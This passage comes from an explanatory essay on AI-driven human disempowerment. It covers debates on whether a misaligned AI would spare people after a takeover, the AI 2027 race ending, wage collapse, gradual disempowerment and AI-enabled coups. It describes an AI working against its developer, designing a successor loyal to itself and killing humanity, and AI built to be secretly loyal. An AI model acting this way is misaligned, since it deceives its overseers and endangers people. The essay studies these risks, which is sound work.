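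Cheap robots could also repair pipes that cities cannot now afford to fix, or build houses for a fraction of today's cost. Whether they did would depend on who directed them and on what people could still pay for or demand.

### Whether an AI in control would spare people

Laws protect people only while someone can enforce them. Even writers on AI risk who agree that an AI takeover is a serious danger disagree about what would happen after one, when AI systems alone would decide who gets the land and the sunlight.

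In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would still kill them, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". He gives three reasons. The AI could use the energy in living things. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligent AI might build another, which could become a rival.

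Soares's point about burning living things for energy is the weakest. He estimates, using a rough figure he says he had not checked for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. An AI could collect the same amount from sunlight in about ten days, and could keep collecting it for billions of years.

Yudkowsky argues that the size of space would not give superintelligent machines a reason to leave the Earth alone, contrary to what many people expect. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that collected all the Sun's light would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77. A billionaire would not miss $77, but he would still need a reason to give it to any particular stranger who asked.

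The machines might still stay near the Sun if they moved into space. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, which would make it the most valuable resource within reach for anyone who wanted to turn matter and energy into computers.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight it can get. He expects companies to build such an AI because they would consider one that was content with a few solar panels a failure and replace it with a more ambitious one. This is a good reason to expect companies to want AI that persists with difficult tasks, but a weaker reason to expect AI that always wants more energy, since a system can work hard at a task that has an end.

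The argument holds within its limits, because a low price does not by itself make anyone buy. But a low price also means that an AI would need to care only a little about people to spare them, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in a reply to Soares's post. He estimates that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Even a very weak preference about what happens to humanity would therefore outweigh the gain. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and people readily spend more than that on preserving the environment or avoiding harm to strangers.

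Christiano thinks pollution from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere, and much more important. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the machines by about a month. Some distant galaxies would move out of their reach in that time because the universe is expanding, but the loss would be tiny, since the machines could spread for billions of years.

Several things might lead an AI to pay that price:

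- **Slight concern.** It might have picked up a little regard for people during its training.
- **Trade.** Other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, might pay it to keep people alive.
- **Caution.** It might be unsure how such beings would react if they learned that it had destroyed the civilisation that made it.

A superintelligent system also seems able to manage the risk of a rival AI. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post argues that the system could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, which would take far fewer resources than feeding that person.

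Soares replies that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole misalignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something like humans, but it might then prefer an improved imitation to actual humans. He suggests that people who love nature might similarly redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, leaving little of the original.

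This is a serious objection, because a preference that training produced by accident could be for almost anything. But it makes the outcome uncertain rather than certainly fatal. Nobody has good evidence about what preferences an AI would have after a takeover, so confident predictions on either side are unjustified.

### Estimates of how many would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, the expected death toll is about half of all living people and the probability of human extinction is about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

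Industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and originally a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. He lowers the second figure to 15 per cent because some AI systems might care a lot. That gives

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72,

or a 72 per cent chance that people are spared. Some AI systems might also not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 per cent.

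For the rest of the extinction risk, Greenblatt adds 4 per cent for an AI that wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and about 5 per cent for the takeover itself, because killing people might make it easier to seize or keep power. If industrial expansion did not cause extinction, he would expect the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the 85 per cent probability that an AI would care even a little. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument would put that probability at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which lowers the chance that people are spared from 72 per cent to about 10. The estimate is useful for showing which assumption matters most, but it cannot settle the disagreement about that assumption.

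People could survive and still lose the Earth. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might destroy the oceans and forests and put the survivors in a shelter. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs would take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI had. Preserving the planet would take the most, though probably still under a billionth. An AI that cared about people only slightly would have reason to choose whichever arrangement satisfied it with the fewest resources.

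### When several AI systems compete

Sparing people would be a tiny sacrifice for all AI systems together, but a much larger one for each system if several were racing one another. In an economy that doubled every year, an AI that held back for a month to protect the climate would fall about 6 per cent behind its rivals. A gap that size could decide a war between evenly matched opponents, and the winner might keep its advantage for ever.

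Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares doubts that these struggles would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. Greenblatt also lists competition among the reasons slight concern for people might not be enough. Another is impatience, since an AI that valued the near future far more than the distant future would see even a month's delay as a large loss. A third is neglect, because people and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even when doing so would take few resources, and an AI might be too.

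Competition is the most troubling of these because it could lead even well-intentioned actors to take what people need. Ten AI systems might all prefer to leave people their farmland, yet each might build on it for fear that another would do so first. They could avoid this by making and enforcing an agreement, and superintelligent systems might be better at that than governments. The same problem could arise without an AI takeover if rival states ran the machine economies and each feared falling behind.

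### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed story of displacement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, called the race ending, a fictional American company finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it. A committee votes six to four to keep using the system because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor becomes a trusted adviser to the government.

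In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States asks a successor AI to industrialise the country as fast as possible, and it builds huge numbers of robots. For about three months in 2030, the machine economy grows around people, spreading factories and solar panels over prairies and icecaps. When the remaining humans become too much of an obstacle, the AI kills them with biological weapons and keeps scans of their brains for later study or revival. Industry keeps growing and expands into space.

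According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In this scenario the AI kills people deliberately, but its motive is the one Soares describes. It doesn't hate people but wants what they are using.

The physical expansion is the least convincing part of the scenario. Humanity ends in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the first superintelligent AI appears at the end of 2027. In Binder's model, which uses current technology, energy production takes more than four years to double. Superintelligent engineers would do better, but they would have to do enormously better to cover the prairies in that time. The ending also doesn't explain why an AI that values human brains enough to scan them would not spend a billionth of its resources on keeping people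 alive. There could be a reason, such as impatience.

*AI 2027* does not claim that events will follow its story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. A vaguer forecast would have been more likely to come true but would have given readers less to examine. Astral Codex Ten adds that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The scenario kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the single most likely year.

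AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group had expected AI to score 85 per cent on a well-known programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. AI sped up AI research less than predicted, which the group now attributes mainly to having overestimated the speed-up at the starting point.

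In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the rest of the story were delayed by the same amount, its final events would come around the end of 2032.

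That last step is shaky because the grades cover only software, computing power and company finances in a single year. The scenario's forecasts in those areas have held up fairly well, though developments came somewhat later than predicted. That accuracy doesn't show that the scenario is right about how fast robots could build power stations or whether an AI would spare anyone.

### Competition for power today

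Data centres already compete with people for electricity, on a far smaller scale. The International Energy Agency estimated that all the world's data centres, most of which did work other than AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and an average of 47 gigawatts. Solar panels laid edge to edge over about 1,200 square kilometres, an area smaller than Greater London, could supply that much. Demand has grown quickly since, but it would have to grow several thousandfold before the panels covered even a few per cent of the world's land.

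The local effects can be much larger, because companies build data centres close together and new power lines take years to plan. In Ireland, which has had one of the sharpest disputes, data centres used about a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban homes. By then, the grid operator had largely stopped agreeing to connect new ones around Dublin because it feared shortages. In the United States, residents have opposed new data centres because of their water use, noise and the cost of the power lines, which may be added to household bills.

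These are ordinary conflicts over who gets a scarce resource and who pays for it. They resemble the early part of the outbidding scenario, because a technology company can often pay more for a megawatt than a household or a small factory can. But nobody has lost their food supply to a data centre, and the electricity mostly runs services that people use. The grid operator in Dublin could also turn the companies away, because they needed a network that other people built and ran, and the Irish government would have had to answer to voters for a blackout.

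## How human labour could lose its economic weight

Few people control anything as indispensable as a city's power grid, but most can work, and so far every economy has depended on workers. Labour also spreads income widely, because where slavery is illegal, nobody can own more than one person's labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the owners of capital (machines, buildings and so on) have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income in developed countries. Most of the rest has gone to workers.

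How much workers can demand depends on how hard they are to replace. After the Black Death killed at least a third of England's people in the 1340s, landowners had to compete for the surviving workers. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law in 1351, but they rose anyway, and a century later a labourer could buy far more than his ancestors could. Machines that did any job as well as a person would have the opposite effect, because they would add to the supply of labour.

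### What caps a wage

If a machine can do a task as well as a person, no employer will pay a person more than the machine would cost for the same amount of work. This cost is a ceiling on the wage, but it does not affect pay while it is higher than what people already earn.

Davidson and Hadshar imagine a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers who each earn $40,000 a year. If it lasts five years, it loses $20,000 of its value a year. Interest at 5 per cent on the purchase price adds $5,000 a year. The total is $25,000 a year, or about $4,200 for each labourer replaced, before electricity and repairs, so a labourer who wanted to keep the job would have to accept roughly a tenth of the old wage.

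The ceiling on wages would be higher while robots were scarce. If investors could earn 100 per cent a year by building more of them, the same robot would have to bring in $120,000 a year, or $20,000 per labourer. Wages might therefore fall when robots became good enough and again as they became plentiful. Cheap robots would also make many goods cheaper, though not land, so a low wage would buy more of those goods.

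*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a similar ceiling for every kind of work. In its model, a skill can earn at most the value of the computing power needed to reproduce it. This applies even to therapists and nurses. If patients prefer a human, the model assumes that an AI system can make up for the missing human touch with more computing power, which raises the ceiling but does not remove it. That is one of the paper's more doubtful assumptions. Audiences still follow human chess champions even though computers have played better for decades, and no amount of computing power would make a machine's game the same product.

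### A falling share and a falling wage

Suppose that people supply 100 units of labour a year and go on doing so, while machines start with 1 unit and double repeatedly.

| Doublings | Human labour | Machine labour | Human share of all labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 100 | 32 | 76% |
| 7 | 100 | 128 | 44% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 15 | 100 | 32,768 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 100 | 1,048,576 | 0.01% |

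People produce as much in the last row as in the first, but their share of the total work shrinks. It is still three-quarters after five doublings, and less than a tenth after ten.

Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling. A year of human work could still earn $40,000 after twenty doublings. The wage determines what a worker can buy, but the share is a better guide to bargaining power. Suppose that machines double every year and can do everything people do. If everyone went on strike after ten doublings, the machines would make up for the lost work in about seven weeks. After twenty doublings, they would need little more than an hour. Restrepo remarks that "we would not be missed" in a fully automated economy, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

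Nobody knows how many doublings the real economy is from this point. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, computers would need another 16 to 23 doublings to match eight billion brains. But Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run millions of artificial researchers, which implies that machines need far less computation than a brain does. If so, far fewer doublings would be needed.

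### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Automation has usually raised wages, and it could keep raising them until shortly before they collapse. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how this could happen on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can perform every task people can. In the paper's model, work consists of many small tasks that require different amounts of computation, and machines learn those that require the least first. The tasks depend on one another, much as extra engines are useless to a car factory without extra wheels.

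The next table applies their formula to an economy with ten units of machinery per worker and tasks that can barely substitute for one another. Output and the wage both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

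At first, automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. Machines do the other tasks so abundantly that output depends on how fast people do theirs, so employers pay them well. Later, the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. When machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, another worker adds no more than another unit of machinery, and the wage falls back to what it would be without automation. Output is eleven times as high, but almost all the gain goes to the owners of the machines.

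The table keeps the number of machines fixed, but owners would build more, which would make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, but never all | They rise with output, by about 2 per cent a year |
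| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. The burst of automation shows that wages can collapse even if some tasks are always left to people, because machines may take over tasks faster than investors can build machines. With the paper's numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 per cent, wages stop growing because the work left to people shrinks faster than the stock of machines grows.

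Land and minerals make the outlook for wages worse, because nobody can build more of them. When Korinek and Suh assume that such resources earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years labour is no scarcer than machinery. A society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. It could also slow automation, but it would give up more and more output by doing so.

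Korinek and Suh's model leaves out much that would matter in practice. For example, its workers can move to any task instantly and, in the main simulations, are identical. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, a shrinking group of top workers may earn ever higher wages while most workers lose.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

Economists often reply that comparative advantage means people will always have work, however good machines become. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or teach 20 lessons, while a person can draft one contract or teach one lesson. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up five contracts for each lesson it teaches, while a person gives up only one. If people teach, each lesson frees three minutes of the AI system's time, and everyone can have more of both services.

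Comparative advantage does imply that some human work will be worth doing at some wage, but that wage may not cover food and rent. If an AI system costs $2 an hour and needs three minutes for a lesson, nobody would pay a person more than 10 cents for the same lesson.

Restrepo adds that people would not keep any essential kind of work to themselves. If only people taught, for example, the growing machine economy would soon need more lessons than they could give. Machines would then start to teach, and their cost would set the price of lessons. Only work that growth does not depend on could stay entirely human. Restrepo calls this work supplementary, and his examples include crafts, hospitality and literature. These jobs would pay less than the ceiling, because otherwise machines would take them over too.

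Horses also had a comparative advantage in the jobs where tractors outperformed them least, but that work came to be worth less than the horses' upkeep. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, and farmers put much of the land that had grown the animals' feed to other uses.

Restrepo's model gives a reason to think people would do better. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the machine economy would have to pay workers as a whole at least what they could earn there. Some workers could still lose, but total wages could not fall below their level before AGI.

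He acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce inputs, because people in the zone would have to compete with the machine economy for them. Horses were in this position because they could not keep farming on their own without fields. People need land too, but they also need ordinary machinery, which largely explains why wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Workers in the model earn high wages because each has ten units of machinery to work with, and they lose those wages when the owners can use the machinery equally well without them. Restrepo replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. Workers who pay rent but receive none could still be worse off.

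The effect on workers also depends on whether chips or algorithms limit automation. If companies knew how to automate every job but lacked the chips, they would use the chips they had where those were most valuable, and in Restrepo's model total wages would rise gradually. If there were enough chips but the algorithms were lacking, each breakthrough could automate a job at once, and the people who did that job would suffer a sudden loss.

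### Who owns the machines

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, a single household does all the work and owns all the machines. When its wages collapse it still becomes richer, because its income from the machines more than makes up for the loss. Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that replace them. If everyone held a decent share of those machines, wages could fall to nothing without anybody going hungry.

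Ownership today is far less equal than that. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the US coefficient is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly ordinary houses, which are of little use for making computers or robots.

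So far, as the rich have accumulated capital, they have tended to earn less on each unit and pay more for the workers who use it, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on accumulation. Trammell and Patel conclude that if AI makes capital a full substitute for labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest at that point and saves the most, unless governments intervene. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up, because cheap labour would no longer attract investment. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes their claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

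Supporting everyone would be cheap if output rose a thousandfold, but collecting a tax on capital could still be difficult, because investors can move their money abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine someone with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment in the other. The second country would then hold twice as much of that person's capital as the first after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, but after only a year if it earns 100 per cent.

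Land cannot be moved to avoid a tax, but owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, so Trammell and Patel think taxing them would not be enough to limit inequality. If output grew a thousandfold, however, 5 per cent of it would be fifty times what the world produces now, far more than enough to keep people fed and housed. Raising the money is therefore a smaller problem than whether the payments would last. People who live on transfers cannot withhold something the payer needs, as a badly treated worker can, and can only appeal to the people who pay them. States might also treat citizens differently once they no longer needed their work.

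### Young workers and the evidence of 2026

The most closely watched evidence on whether AI is already replacing workers comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and finds no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

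Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap among more experienced workers. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

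Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown AI to be the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

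The main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work, which makes it harder to train and supervise beginners. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When both are considered together, the effect of remote work remains, but that of AI is often indistinguishable from zero. In a study of pay, the economist Joshua Mask similarly found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but found no consistent harm in those exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers*, 2026).

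The timing gives some support to both the AI and remote-work explanations. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so AI chatbots cannot have started it. But remote work does not obviously explain why the gap was still widening in 2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they control for remote work. The two causes are hard to separate because many of the same desk jobs are exposed to both. They may also reinforce each other, since dividing a junior job into written tasks for a remote worker makes it easier to give those tasks to AI.

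Studies of the whole labour market find that AI has had small effects or none. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes an analysis with the Budget Lab at Yale that found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab still found no clear effect on employment in October 2026.

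Goldman Sachs estimates that AI removes about 25,000 American jobs a month by replacing workers and adds about 9,000 by assisting them, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month comes to roughly 0.1 per cent of American jobs a year. An OECD survey described in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) found that employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut staff. Growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so this does not show that AI created the jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effect on jobs is appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment, so much of it may be easy to miss.

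Payroll data can show which jobs AI takes over first and whether the people who would have done them find other work, but not what would happen if there were no other work to find, because today's workers can still move to tasks that machines do badly. Under Korinek and Suh's formula, wages are more than six times their starting level when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks. Wage data collected at that point would suggest that automation was good for workers, although they would soon lose nearly all they had gained.

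The gap for young workers is equally weak evidence that a collapse has begun. Farm labourers and typists lost far more of their jobs to machines in the twentieth century, yet average wages rose. A better warning sign would be pay falling across whole occupations towards the cost of using a machine for the same work, when the workers had no better jobs to move to. Office workers could reach that point long before anyone else. Until robots can reliably nurse patients and repair roofs, people who lose desk jobs can compete for manual ones, and the main effect on manual workers may be more applicants for each job.

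## How states and culture could stop depending on people

People whose work had lost its value would still have votes, and they would far outnumber the owners of the machines. They could vote for a share of the machines' income, or for limits on what AI may do. But a vote protects people only if the government respects the result, and governments do so partly because they need voters.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could end the need for people in the economy, culture and the state. People would gradually lose power as a result, even if every AI system obeyed its users.

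### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call a large social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think most economies and states today are fairly well aligned, though not necessarily just. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest of the alignment comes from the systems' dependence on people, since a company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a king who cares only about his army has to keep enough people fed to serve in it. This dependence is easy to overlook because no large society has ever existed without it.

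Deliberate controls on rulers, such as elections, often work only because rulers depend on people. In February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won a presidential election in the Philippines. About thirty of the technicians tabulating the votes walked out over what they saw as fraud. Part of the army then rebelled, crowds filled the streets to protect the rebels, and troops refused to fire on them. Marcos fled the country. The election removed him because he needed technicians to cheat and soldiers to shoot for him, and too many refused. If software had counted the votes and drones had guarded the palace, he might have stayed in power.

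Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions need people less as AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more tasks. Institutions can then ignore people's wishes with fewer consequences, so votes, strikes and boycotts lose much of their force. Institutions also already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Changes in one institution would also weaken people's influence over the others. Eventually, people would no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens.

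### The economy

In the United States, households buy about 70 per cent of what the economy produces, so companies mostly make what people want. If a tenth of all households boycotted a company with a typical mix of customers, it would lose 7 per cent of its sales. If wages had collapsed and households bought only 5 per cent of output, it would lose 0.5 per cent from the same boycott.

Companies would hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. A financial firm prospers after adopting an AI system that trades better than its staff, so its competitors do the same. At first, the AI makes the firm's managers more powerful. Years later, a board overrules its AI's advice and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the legal right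 to decide, but it now defers to the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe two pressures that would speed up the change. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules for them, while AI brings few such costs. Companies and students also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer competent people to fall back on.

People might still live well. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people remain rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and *absolute disempowerment* when they struggle to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could easily go unnoticed because national income would be growing fast.

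### Culture

Ideas, customs and stories have always needed people to pass them on. This limits how much harm they can do, because a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful.

AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, and they increasingly read what other AI systems have written, so an idea could spread without any human believing it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly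 because models could easily reproduce it.

The speed of cultural change is a separate problem. Societies took decades to learn how to live with spam and social media, and AI could produce more persuasive conspiracy theories faster than people learn to recognise them. AI can also offer unlimited patience and affection, which most people cannot easily get from each other. Human culture might even flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

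The claim about culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, culture shapes what people want, so when tastes change, it is hard to tell whether people have lost influence over culture or simply come to like different things.

### The state

Governments granted many political rights when they needed something in return. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they depended on their subjects for taxes and military service. Governments also depend on people to carry out their decisions, which restrains them day to day. Police officers can decline to make an arrest, and officials can apply a harsh rule leniently.

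A government that taxed a few AI companies and policed its cities with machines would have less reason to bargain with its citizens. Rulers might also prefer machines because machines that remain under control do not take bribes, build a following of their own or refuse orders for reasons of conscience. Rivalry with other states adds to the pressure, since a country that waits for human officers and planners to make decisions may lose to one that does not.

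Elections could continue, but politicians might depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens might need AI to understand the resulting laws, and an oversight board might need it to check the work of other AI systems.

### How each change feeds the others

Suppose a country's companies replace most of their office staff with AI. Income tax receipts fall, and the government comes to depend on taxes from a few very profitable companies. Those companies use their wealth to lobby for lighter rules and pay for media that present automation as progress. Voters and ministers become more comfortable with AI in government, which leads to larger contracts for the same companies. Tobacco companies used lobbying and media to influence laws and public attitudes for decades, even though they still depended on people to buy cigarettes.

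Attempts to protect people in one area can also weaken their position in another. For example, if the state taxes the machines and pays everyone an income, it no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and they depend on it for money. A government that regulates AI-made propaganda gains power over what citizens may read.

This could all happen even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked, whether that was to raise profits, win an election or shorten a queue. Misalignment would make the drift worse, but fixing misalignment would not be enough to stop it, because the drift comes from what owners have reason to ask for.

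### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future to the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. A government funded by taxes has a reason to build schools and courts, because productive citizens pay more tax, while one funded by oil needs little more than wells, pipelines and guards. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on companies and states, because both would earn their income from machines and get no return on investing in people.

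They also think the effect would be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and they have to plan for the day the oil runs out. Advanced AI could run the ministries and armies too, and it would not run out.

But oil states differ a great deal. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and has one of the highest living standards in the world. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government, since Norway had a stable democracy and honest officials long before it found oil. They also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Botswana is encouraging because its democracy was only a year old when prospectors found diamonds there in 1967, yet it kept holding elections even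 as diamonds came to supply a large part of its revenue. In 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost an election and handed over power peacefully.

These cases are reassuring for established democracies, but neither country ever stopped needing its people. Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians do nearly all the work of its government. Kuwait is closer to what Drago and Laine describe, because oil supplies about nine-tenths of its state revenue. Its elected parliament often defied the government, but the emir suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

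Oil-rich autocracies also differ in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil income per person and were both very poor in 1971. By 2010, child deaths per thousand births had fallen from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine do not expect this fear to protect people from the intelligence curse, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolts much less dangerous to a ruler.

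The comparison with oil is also imperfect because an oil field stays valuable for decades, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition would push down its price and much of the benefit would go to customers. The profits that could make a government independent of its citizens might then be small, or might go to the owners of land, power stations and chip factories.

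The resource curse is therefore good evidence that governments have an incentive to neglect people they don't need, but weaker evidence that they will, because strong institutions have often resisted that incentive. Carvalho (2025) is similarly cautious in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He treats an AI-driven concentration of wealth that breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, and thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

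### When a few people seize power

Rulers might take many years to stop needing people, but a small group could use the change to seize power in days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that obedient machines would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

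Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways in which AI more capable than people could make coups easier:

- **Open loyalty.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalty.** The people who build an AI system could make it secretly loyal to themselves. An army might then buy robots that passed every inspection and later turned on it.
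- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or company leaders could have sole use of AI with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. It might not look like a coup at first. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson includes the case of an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances one at a time.

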